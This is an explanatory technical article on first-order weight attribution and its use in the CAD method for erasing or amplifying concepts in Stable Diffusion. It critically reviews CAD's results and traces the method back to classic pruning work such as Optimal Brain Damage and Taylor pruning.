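# Attributing the outputs of language models and other generators to their weights

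## What does it mean to attribute an output to a model's weights?

First-order weight attribution estimates how much each weight of a neural network contributes to some behaviour, such as drawing a parachute or completing a sentence with the right name. Each weight's score is its value multiplied by the gradient of a number that measures the behaviour. The score estimates how far that number would fall if the weight were zero. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) used such scores, under the name CAD, to find the weights responsible for individual concepts in image generators. The scores may be less accurate for language models, because they have a different structure and produce their output differently.

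### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic. In a typical layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the units compute are called activations, and they vary with the input.

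A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which a single number computed from the network's output changes when that weight changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient of the error to decide whether to increase or decrease each weight. Attribution computes the same kind of gradient after training, without changing the weights.

### Transformers and diffusion models

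Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a compact account of a transformer's parts. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum kept separately for each position in the text. Every later layer computes a result from the current sum and adds it back in.

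The layers alternate between attention and feed-forward computation. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier position, mixes the vectors from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. These proportions are usually called "attention weights", but they are activations because they depend on the input. A feed-forward layer, often called an MLP, handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix produces the logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts them into probabilities.

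Elhage and colleagues leave out normalisation to simplify the mathematics, but working models depend on it. In the transformer of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the attention block and the feed-forward block both begin by rescaling their input to a standard size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same placement in gpt-oss-120b, a large open model with 36 layers, a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide and 116.83 billion weights. Of these weights, 114.71 billion are in the feed-forward layers and only 0.96 billion in attention. The imbalance is unusually large because each feed-forward layer holds 128 alternative sub-networks, of which the model uses four for any one token. Still, a ranking of all the weights in such a model would consist mostly of feed-forward weights.

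A language model of this type generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the text with that token added becomes the next input.

A diffusion model generates by removing noise. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain, the method starts from a process that gradually corrupts data into noise, and a network learns to run that process backwards. Nguyen and colleagues write the corrupted image at time step t as

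xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise and aₜ shrinks as t grows. The network receives xₜ and t, usually along with a text prompt, and training reduces the squared error of its guess at ε. To make a new image, the model begins with pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step. Latent diffusion models do all this on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end. The recipe also underlies leading generators of audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026).

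To produce one output, a diffusion model reuses its weights at every denoising step, and a language model does so at every token. Anyone measuring "the output" therefore has to choose which steps or tokens to count.

### Components, ablation and the objective

A component is any part of a network that can be removed on its own, such as a weight, a row of a weight matrix, a neuron, an attention head or a layer. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, let the investigator choose the size of the components. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they used 64,512 weight vectors. Nguyen and colleagues used single weights.

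Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. Here it means setting the component to zero, unless another replacement is named.

The objective J is the single number, computed from the model's output, whose change is being attributed. For image classifiers, Shah and colleagues used the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. It is positive when the model is right. For GPT-2, they treated each next token as a classification problem and averaged the margin over the tokens of a short story. Nguyen and colleagues allow J to be any real-valued measure of how well a diffusion model generates a concept. One of their choices is the negative of the training error on pictures of that concept, so a higher J means a better rendering. Using the error itself would reverse the sign of every score.

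An attribution method has to say something about many possible ablations. With n components there are 2ⁿ sets that one could remove, far too many to try. The additive model compresses all of them into n + 1 numbers. Let mᵢ be 1 if component i survives and 0 if it has been ablated. Then

J after ablation ≈ b + s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ

The predicted J is the sum of the remaining components' scores plus a constant b. Shah and colleagues call the task of finding such scores component attribution.

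The additive form cannot represent interactions between components. Suppose two attention heads do the same job, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both ruins the output. Both heads must score zero to match the single removals, so the additive model wrongly predicts that removing both does no damage. Shah and colleagues concede that a sum of fixed effects is the wrong form for a network full of nonlinear steps, and they treat its accuracy as an empirical question.

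### Deriving the first-order score

The scores can be obtained by running many random ablations and fitting the additive model by regression. Nguyen and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for diffusion models, because each trial requires generating images through many steps, so they computed the scores from a Taylor expansion instead. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there plus the gradient times the distance moved.

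Let w be the full list of weights and w̃ the same list with the weights in some set S changed to zero. Each weight in S moves from wᵢ to 0, a displacement of −wᵢ, and the others do not move. The expansion gives

J(w̃) ≈ J(w) − Σ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ, summed over the weights in S.

The predicted fall in J is the sum of the terms wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ, and each term is the first-order score of one weight. These scores fit the additive model exactly, with b equal to J(w) minus the sum of all the scores. The score of a row or a whole head is the sum of its weights' scores. Shah and colleagues use the same quantity as one of their baselines, "gradient-times-parameter", but with the opposite sign because they record the change in J rather than the fall.

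Removing a component with a positive score (a positive component) should lower J, and removing one with a negative score (a negative component) should raise it.

The expansion omits all terms beyond the first order. The largest of these is usually the second-order term, which depends on how the gradient changes as the weights move and includes a product for every pair of removed weights. Taylor expansions are reliable for small changes, but ablation sets a weight to zero, which may be a large change. The approximation is most likely to be accurate when the removed weights are few and small, or when J is nearly linear in them.

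The gradient's main advantage is that it takes little computation. The forward pass computes J and stores the activations. The backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer from J towards the input to find how sensitive J is to each unit's sum. A weight's gradient is that sensitivity times the activation the weight multiplies, added up over every place where the network uses the weight. Since J is one number, a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the weights. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. By comparison, ablating the weights of gpt-oss-120b one by one would take almost 117 billion forward passes.

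The backward pass needs extra memory for the stored activations. If J is an average over many prompts or noise levels, the passes must cover all of them, but the number of passes still does not depend on the number of weights.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy network has two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and the objective J = max(0, w₁ + w₂). The sum is 2, so J = 2. Because the sum is positive, both gradients equal 1. The first-order scores are 3 × 1 = 3 for w₁ and −1 × 1 = −1 for w₂. The constant b is 2 − (3 − 1) = 0.

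| Weights set to zero | J predicted by the scores | Actual J |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| w₁ | −1 | 0 |
| w₂ | 3 | 3 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The first weight is a positive component and the second a negative one, and both scores have the correct sign. Removing w₂ raises J by 1, as predicted. Removing w₁ lowers J by only 2, instead of the predicted 3. The gradient was correct at the starting point, but as w₁ goes to 0, the sum falls below zero, where J is constant.

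No other pair of scores would predict every row correctly. Regression on all four rows gives scores of 2.5 and −0.5 with a constant of 0.25, which leaves an error of 0.25 in each row instead of an error of 1 in a single row.

The flat region can cause worse errors when the network starts inside it. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3, J and both gradients are zero, so both weights score zero, even though removing w₂ would raise J to 1.

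### Other things an output can be attributed to

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what they score. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt. Data attribution scores training examples, and the simplest way to do this is to retrain the model without one example and compare the results. Component attribution scores parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues point out that all three rely on the same techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations), which is why a formula for pixels often has a counterpart for weights. Their results still aren't interchangeable, because a word in the prompt can matter greatly to an output without it being clear which weights turned the word into that output.

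Much of the work on component attribution in language models concerns activations. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient. Shah and colleagues note that these methods closely resemble removing weights and gradient-times-parameter, and that the main difference is what gets changed. A patch alters one computation on one input, whereas a zeroed weight stays zero for every input. Still, zeroing all the weights that lead out of a neuron has the same effect as holding its activation at zero on every input.

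A weight is the same for every input, but its attribution score depends on the prompts or images used to compute the gradient. A different set can change how the weights rank.

### What an ablation measures

Shah and colleagues warn that ablating a component, as their method does, is not the same as removing it. The rest of the network keeps running on activations that differ from those it produced in training. Some of the change in J may come from that disturbance rather than from the loss of the component's contribution.

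Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the disturbance "spoofing". To estimate the size of each, they replaced a component's output with the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions. Like zero, this constant carries no information about the input, so any extra harm from replacing the output with zero must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small as it completed sentences with the name of the person who receives an object. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero, so almost nine tenths of the component's apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. Replacing the output with its average did less harm than replacing it with zero, but the best constant did only 33.0% as much harm as the average.

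Those figures are for whole heads and blocks, and they may overstate the problem for single weights. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation. Zero is a more plausible neutral value for a weight, because a connection with zero weight carries nothing, and setting one weight to zero removes a single term from a sum. Setting thousands to zero together can still push the sums far from their usual range. A first-order score estimates the effect of setting weights to zero, so even a perfectly accurate score would include the effects of spoofing as well as deletion.

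Not every departure from normal activations matters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common ways of altering activations cause such departures. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally inactive, since the output can then seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) suggests a practical control for a vision model, which is to measure how much of the effect any disturbance of the same size in the same place would have caused. For weight scores, a comparable control would be to zero randomly chosen weights of similar magnitude in the same layers.

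## What did first-order weight attribution find in image diffusion models?

Nguyen and colleagues presented Component Attribution for Diffusion Model (CAD) at NeurIPS 2025. They used first-order scores to choose which weights of an image generator to set to zero. Zeroing about one weight in a thousand was usually enough to stop the generator from drawing a given object, and zeroing a different small set made it draw the object more reliably. They concluded that the knowledge of a concept is stored in a small number of weights. The edits mostly worked, but they are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they first appear.

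Most experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open latent diffusion model that generates images from text prompts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a denoising network called a UNet predicts the noise in the image. The UNet combines convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. Each transformer block has a self-attention layer, which moves information between parts of the image, a cross-attention layer, which brings in information from the prompt, and a feed-forward layer. Nguyen and colleagues edited only the UNet.

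### Why not fit the scores by regression?

Shah and colleagues needed 50,000 random ablations to fit scores for an image classifier with 2,306 components, and 200,000 for one with 82,944, or about 2.4 per component. At that rate, fitting a score for each weight in a UNet with hundreds of millions of weights would take around a billion ablations.

The number of weights is a stronger reason to avoid regression than the compute needed to generate images for every trial, which Nguyen and colleagues gave as a reason. Trials require generating images only if J depends on finished images. The objectives they chose depend only on noise predictions at randomly drawn steps, which take a few forward passes each.

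The first-order method takes less compute than regression but may be less accurate. Shah and colleagues removed a random 5% of the filters from an ImageNet classifier and compared predicted with actual changes. Regression scores reached a correlation of 0.65. The best of four alternatives, which ablated each filter separately, reached 0.34. The first-order score was one of the other three, so its correlation was no higher than 0.34. The test used whole filters in a classifier, so it does not measure how accurate the scores are for single weights in a UNet.

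### The two objectives

For erasing, J measures how much the prompt changes the model's prediction:

J = average of ‖Φ(xₜ, c₀, t) − Φ(xₜ, c, t)‖²

Here Φ is the predicted noise, xₜ is a noisy image, c is the concept prompt (such as "parachute") and c₀ is a base prompt, such as an empty string. A large J means the word "parachute" strongly affects the prediction. If J falls to zero, the word no longer affects the prediction.

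Nguyen and colleagues hold the first term fixed when they compute the gradient, so the score estimates how far removing a weight would move the prediction for "parachute" towards the original model's prediction for the empty prompt. In practice, zeroing a weight changes both predictions. Without the fixed target, however, J could also fall because the prediction for the empty prompt had moved towards the one for "parachute".

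The obvious alternative was the ordinary training error on pictures of the concept. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that erasing a concept by maximising that error gave worse results on closely related concepts. Nguyen and colleagues took their erasing objective from the same paper.

For amplifying, they did use the training error, with its sign reversed:

J = −average of ‖ε − Φ(xₜ, c, t)‖²

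where ε is the noise actually added to a picture of the concept. For each object they used five photographs. A weight has a negative score here if removing it should improve the model's noise predictions on those photographs.

CAD removes weights both to erase a concept and to amplify it, but it uses a different objective for each, so the two sets of weights are not opposite ends of one ranking. For instance, the same weight could be positive under both objectives.

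### The two algorithms

CAD-Erase works as follows:

1. Generate images of the concept with the unedited model.
2. Add noise to them and compute every weight's score under the erasing objective.
3. Select the k weights with the highest scores.
4. Set those weights to zero.

CAD-Amplify starts from existing pictures, uses the amplifying objective, and zeroes the k weights with the lowest scores. Both algorithms edit the model once, so image generation takes no longer than before.

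In the erasing experiments, Nguyen and colleagues also capped the removals at a fixed percentage of each row of a weight matrix. A row holds all the weights that feed one output unit, so the cap prevents the edit from disconnecting a unit. The cap also spreads the removals across more rows, because a row with many high-scoring weights keeps some of them, so the removed weights are not simply the highest-scoring ones in the network.

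In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) had already erased concepts by zeroing about 0.12% of a model's weights. They scored each weight in the second matrix of a feed-forward layer by its size times the size of the activation it multiplies, and compared scores within each row. They zeroed only weights that scored higher on prompts with the concept than on matching prompts without it. The score uses no gradient and has no sign, so it cannot distinguish weights that promote a concept from those that suppress it.

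### Checking the scores on random removals

To test the approximation, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed a small random portion of the weights and compared the actual change in J with the change predicted by summing the removed weights' scores. They did this 1,000 times and report a good Pearson correlation between the two.

The weights that CAD removes are far from random, however. A random 0.1% of the weights contains, on average, only one in a thousand of the top-scoring 0.1%, so the check hardly touches the weights that matter most for editing. There are several reasons to expect larger errors among them:

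- A high score often belongs to a large weight, which has further to move to reach zero.
- If the scores contain errors, ranking favours the overestimates, because a weight is more likely to reach the top when its error is positive.
- Weights that serve the same concept may interact more than randomly chosen ones do.

Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be perfect if every prediction were twice the actual change. A more direct test would zero the top-scoring weights in sets of increasing size and compare the predicted fall in J with the actual fall. The erasing experiments remove those weights, but they measure the content of the finished pictures instead of J.

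### Erasing objects

Nguyen and colleagues erased ten object classes, one at a time, by removing 0.1% of the components. They generated 500 images per class and used a ResNet-50 classifier to check whether each image showed the requested object. They compared CAD with ConceptPrune and three other methods, ESD, UCE and RECE. ESD fine-tunes the UNet away from the concept. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention matrices so that the concept's name produces something else, and RECE further edits a model that UCE has edited. The accuracies below are averages over the ten classes.

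| Method | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on the other nine | Time to erase one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.2% | 78.2% | – |
| CAD-Erase | 1.8% | 71.2% | 66 s |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3% | 66.0% | 230 s |
| ESD | 0.7% | 51.2% | 5,691 s |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% | 9 s |
| RECE | 0.1% | 77.8% | 26 s |

CAD beat ConceptPrune, the method most similar to it, on both measures. Nguyen and colleagues describe CAD as on par with UCE and RECE, which is generous, because RECE erased more and did almost no damage to the other classes, whereas CAD lowered accuracy on them by seven percentage points on average. The largest drop came from erasing "garbage truck", which lowered accuracy on the other classes from 77.4% to 63.7%. CAD was better than UCE at erasing "church" and "garbage truck", where UCE left accuracy at about 15%.

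CAD was also slower than UCE and RECE for objects, but faster for art styles. For styles, CAD still takes 66 seconds, while UCE takes 386 and RECE takes 470 because they need extra computation to preserve other styles.

None of these comparisons includes a control with randomly chosen weights, so it is unclear how much of the seven-point loss depends on which weights were changed.

### Explicit content and art styles

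To erase nudity, Nguyen and colleagues removed the top 0.075% of positive components for the prompt "naked". They then generated images from 4,702 prompts known to elicit inappropriate pictures and counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector. The count fell from 798 to 43, the lowest of the methods compared (ConceptPrune was next with 62). Detections of male genitalia fell only from 18 to 13.

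On 30,000 ordinary captions, the edited model's images matched their text almost exactly as well as before. Their FID, which measures distance from real photographs, improved from 14.1 to 12.4 (lower is better). This is the strongest result for CAD because the edit removed most of the target content without measurably harming other images.

The results for art styles were mixed. Nguyen and colleagues erased the styles of five painters and compared pictures before and after each edit using LPIPS, a measure of the visible difference between two images. A good edit greatly changes pictures in the target painter's style while barely changing those in other painters' styles. On average, CAD scored 0.25 for the target and 0.11 for the other painters, close to RECE's 0.24 and 0.10. For Van Gogh and Andy Warhol, CAD changed the target style less than any competing method did. Removing Rembrandt's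 style could also affect Caravaggio's, which resembles it, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some components contribute to both styles.

### Amplifying a concept

Nguyen and colleagues also hypothesized that some components suppress a concept, so that removing them would strengthen it. Negative scores alone would not establish this. For example, when a layer's output does not depend on the overall scale of its weights, the weights' scores must sum to zero, so some will be negative whatever the concept. Removing the weights and observing the effect gives better evidence.

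Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a recognisable cassette player only 7.2% of the time. After CAD-Amplify removed negative components, the figure rose to 27.6%. Four other classes also improved:

| Class | Before | After | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% | 79.2% | 76.3% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
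| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 93.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% |

These gains are too large and consistent to be noise, but it is less clear what they measure, because the same ResNet-50 classifier evaluated the results and screened the five photographs used to compute the scores. Some of the improvement may come from pictures that look more like typical ImageNet photographs, which are easier for the classifier to label. Removing the 0.1% of components identified as negative for "naked" had a smaller effect, raising the count of exposed body parts from 798 to 991.

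Nguyen and colleagues also tried to weaken the concept by enlarging negative components instead of removing them. Doubling them cut average accuracy on the target class to 3.5% and left accuracy on the other classes at 70.6%, almost the same result as removing positive components. Multiplying them by 1.5 had no visible effect, and tripling them reduced accuracy on the other classes to 35.8%.

The first-order formula predicts that multiplying weights by 1.5 would change J half as much as doubling them. Accuracy is a different measure from J and can change abruptly when pictures stop being recognisable. Even so, the change from no effect to almost complete erasure suggests that the network's response is far from linear over this range. Removing a weight changes its value by the same amount as doubling it, in the opposite direction.

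### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, CAD reduced nine of the ten objects to 6.4% or less. The exception, "church", fell from 90.6% to only 38.0%, compared with 23.2% under UCE and 6.8% under RECE. But CAD damaged the other classes less than it had on version 1.4. They averaged about 79%, within roughly two points of the unedited model, compared with 73% under UCE and 68% under RECE. RECE's advantage on version 1.4 therefore doesn't hold generally.

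Explicit content was harder to remove from version 2.1. The count of exposed body parts fell from 761 to 277 under CAD and to 18 under RECE, though RECE's images matched ordinary captions less well. Amplification was also less consistent. "Parachute" rose from 63.2% to 96.4%, but "cassette player" rose only from 15.6% to 18.6%, and the count of exposed body parts only from 761 to 786.

Nguyen and colleagues removed at most 0.03% of the weights from Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, and the count on the same prompts fell from 748 to 95. It fell by more than 97% on two sets of adversarial prompts, which were written to get around safety measures. They did not report erasing objects from this model, so it is unclear whether doing so would have made its images of other classes worse.

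### Which parts of the network can CAD edit?

The main results for objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are identical to those that Nguyen and colleagues list for feed-forward layers alone. When they removed positive components from other parts of the UNet, the edits were much worse:

| Part of the UNet | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
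| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

They conclude that the weights outside the feed-forward layers are highly entangled, meaning that each one contributes to many concepts. That would explain the damage to other classes, but so would inaccurate scores, because an edit to the wrong weights would miss its target and damage other classes.

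The results for individual classes make this a serious possibility. Removing the "golf ball" weights from the residual connections left golf balls at 35.2% and the other nine classes at 5.9%. In cross-attention, removing the "church" weights lowered churches by 32 points and the other classes by 39. If the method had chosen weights for their importance to churches, removing them should have hurt churches the most. Separating the two explanations would require comparing predicted with actual changes in J within each part of the network, for the target and for the other classes.

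Whichever explanation is right, the successful edits show only that CAD works on feed-forward weights. The prompt enters the UNet through cross-attention, and UCE edits those weights with little damage, so they do offer a way to erase concepts, but combining first-order scores with zeroing did not reveal it.

### Is the knowledge localised?

Under Nguyen and colleagues' localisation hypothesis, removing a small set of components should stop the model from generating a concept and leave other concepts unaffected. The experiments largely support the first prediction for feed-forward weights. The second is not strictly true even for these weights, given the seven-point loss, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed components probably serve several concepts. When they varied how many components they removed, the other classes declined sharply only after the erased class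 had nearly reached zero, which they take as a sign that concepts are mostly separate.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some damage is unavoidable. They measured how much of the region of activations that a concept occupies also belongs to other concepts, and called this share κ. It was 0.81 for "horse", which overlaps with "donkey" and "mare", but only 0.27 for "castle". Under assumptions about how smoothly images depend on activations, they proved that

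γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

where γ bounds the average shift in activations on prompts for other concepts, ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased one, and L limits how fast the content of an image can change with the activations. More overlap or more thorough erasure means a larger minimum shift. None of the thirteen erasing methods that they tested combined strong erasure with strong preservation of related concepts.

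This limit probably explains little of CAD's damage to objects. The ten classes include a church, a fish and a golf ball, which should overlap much less than horses and donkeys. That also makes the object experiments an easy test of whether CAD spares related concepts. Rembrandt and Caravaggio are a harder test, and the damage was visible in that case.

A model can also stop drawing something on request without losing the ability to draw it. Nguyen and colleagues ran two attacks that use the edited model's own weights to search for prompts that bring the concept back. The attacks succeeded in 46% and 56% of cases for "parachute" and 40% and 48% for "church". Nguyen and colleagues count these results in favour of localisation because several rival methods did worse. But if the removed weights had held all the model's knowledge of parachutes, the attacks should not have succeeded so often.

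*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) reported a clearer case of the same problem with memorised training images. The study tested two pruning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of which used the same kind of score as ConceptPrune. After pruning, the model reproduced 20% of the memorised images under one method and none under the other. Kowalczuk and colleagues then optimised the text embedding, the vectors that the UNet receives in place of a prompt, and recovered 99% and 72% of the images respectively. Different embeddings that produced the same image also led the pruning methods to select different weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that memorised images are not concepts, and they did not test CAD. But their results show that pruning can stop a prompt from producing an image while leaving the image in the weights.

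### Earlier evidence that knowledge is distributed

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the part of the prompt that named an attribute, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched the original prompt. Then they restored the original activations of one layer at a time, at every denoising step, and checked whether the picture matched again.

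Many of the UNet's 70 layers could restore the picture, and which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colour or action. Most cross-attention layers were unimportant, but one in the middle of the network mattered for action. In the text encoder, a single layer restored the picture for every attribute. This was the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject. Basu and colleagues concluded that knowledge is distributed in the UNet and localised in the text encoder.

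The two findings are compatible. A thousandth of a UNet's weights can still lie in many layers, and CAD's cap on removals per row spreads them out further. Nguyen and colleagues use "localised" to mean few in number, whereas Basu and colleagues asked whether the knowledge sits in one place. The interventions also differ. Restoring a layer tests whether its activations are enough to bring an attribute back, while zeroing weights tests whether they are necessary.

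Even among whole layers, which ones seem to matter depends on the intervention. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. In Stable Diffusion XL, only 5% of the UNet's layers could restore the picture, and no single layer of the text encoder could. They then instead gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, while the other layers received the original prompt. With this intervention, three of Stable Diffusion XL's 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style, and five were enough to control objects.

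Cross-attention seemed mostly unimportant when the 2023 tracing restored activations, controlled whole attributes when the 2024 work changed the prompt that a layer receives, and was a poor place to delete weights with CAD. These interventions test different things. A ranking of weights also leaves out how they work together. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) addresses this in a newer image generator by tracing how learned features in earlier layers contribute to those in later ones.

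## Which earlier methods does it resemble?

Weight times gradient dates from the late 1980s, when researchers used it to decide which parts of a network to delete. It has since reappeared in both pruning, which makes networks smaller, and attribution, which explains their outputs. The two fields use different names for their scores and mostly have different objectives, but many of the scores are closely related and some are identical.

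### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know how much a network's error would rise without a given unit. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training data for every unit. Instead, they imagined a switch α on each unit, with α = 1 for a working unit and α = 0 for a deleted one, and estimated the rise from the slope at α = 1:

E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α

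The same approach works for a single weight. If c·w replaces w in the network, the chain rule gives ∂J/∂c = w·∂J/∂w at c = 1. The first-order score is therefore the slope of J with respect to the weight's switch, c.

Mozer and Smolensky deleted the unit with the smallest estimate, retrained the network and repeated the process. They kept the estimate's sign, so a unit whose removal seemed likely to reduce the error went first. They wanted to understand networks as well as shrink them. In one test, a network sorted toy trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features. When they trimmed the inputs to two, the remaining pair was sufficient for the task in all 100 runs, whereas random trimming would succeed 9.5% of the time.

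The order of the scores was more reliable than their size. One network needed only one of its four inputs. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36, but the estimated increase was 0.46.

The choice of objective could even change which unit scored higher. Another network learned a rule that covered 15 cases and an exception that covered one, with a hidden unit for each. When Mozer and Smolensky measured the absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, the rule unit wrongly scored lower, at 0.029 against 0.033. The squared error flattens out as an output approaches its target, and the network had learned the rule's cases more accurately than the exception, so the rule unit's score shrank more.

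### Why Optimal Brain Damage drops the first-order term

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, started from a longer Taylor expansion. If gᵢ is the gradient of the error for weight i and hᵢᵢ is its second derivative, deleting a set of weights changes the error by

Σ (−wᵢgᵢ + ½hᵢᵢwᵢ²) + interactions between weights + higher-order terms

Training ends near a minimum of the average error. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the first-order score of every weight is zero too. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first-order term, along with the interactions and higher-order terms, which left ½hᵢᵢwᵢ² as the "saliency" of each weight.

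They tested this on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that reads handwritten digits. As they deleted the least salient parameters, the summed saliencies predicted the rise in error well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the neglected terms became important. When they retrained the network after deletion, they could remove about 60% of its parameters with almost no loss in performance.

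These second derivatives cannot be negative at a minimum, so the saliencies cannot be either. Optimal Brain Damage therefore has no counterpart to the negative components in CAD.

Real networks do not reach an exact minimum. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in trained convolutional networks, and that keeping the first-order term significantly improved pruning under some approximations. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) still drops the term, on the grounds that the gradient is close to zero.

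### Taylor pruning

A weight can also have a large effect on individual examples when its average gradient is zero. Suppose increasing a weight improves the output for half the training pictures and harms it equally for the other half. The average gradient is then zero, although the weight matters for every picture.

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) scored each feature map, the output of one convolutional filter, by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the loss. It took the absolute value of this score for each example, then averaged. If the signed values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average is zero, but their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). A feature map with strong but opposing effects on different examples therefore still gets a high score. Pruning by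 the absolute change in loss also gave better accuracy than pruning by the signed change.

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) instead squares the product of weight and gradient. On large image classifiers, the resulting ranking of filters correlated above 93% with a ranking based on measured effects. Removing 30% of ResNet-101's parameters cut its computation by 40% and lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

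The squared score can also be used to estimate the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, as in most classifiers, averaging the squared gradient over examples gives a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Pruning methods often substitute this matrix for the second derivatives, according to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026). With that substitution, computing (w·∂E/∂w)² for each example and averaging the results gives an estimate of hw², which is twice the saliency.

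### Why a concept-specific objective has a slope

CAD avoids the vanishing gradient because its objective J is the distance between the model's predictions for "parachute" and for an empty prompt, not the average training loss. Training does not minimise this distance, which must be large for the model to draw parachutes on request, so there is no reason to expect the gradient of J to be zero.

The amplifying objective uses the training error for only one concept. Training minimises the average error over all concepts, so the error on a single concept, such as cassette players, can still have a slope if the errors on other concepts slope the other way.

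This affects how to interpret negative components. At an exact minimum, each weight's scores under this objective must average to zero over the whole training set, so a weight with a negative score for cassette players must have a positive score for something else. Removing it may strengthen cassette players because the weight contributes to other concepts and interferes with this one, rather than because it specifically suppresses cassette players. The small losses in other classes after amplification fit this explanation but do not prove it.

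The choice of J can also bring the problem back. Syed, Rager and Conmy point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that attribution patching fails when J is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the modified model's output probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is never negative and is zero for the unmodified model, so its gradient there is zero. The erasing objective would fail in the same way if it compared the prediction for "parachute" with the original model's prediction for "parachute".

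### Pruning before training

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) uses the switch on each weight to prune a network before training it. It computes w·∂L/∂w for each weight on one batch of examples and keeps the weights for which this product has the largest absolute value. The sign matters less at this stage because training can still change a weight that currently raises the loss.

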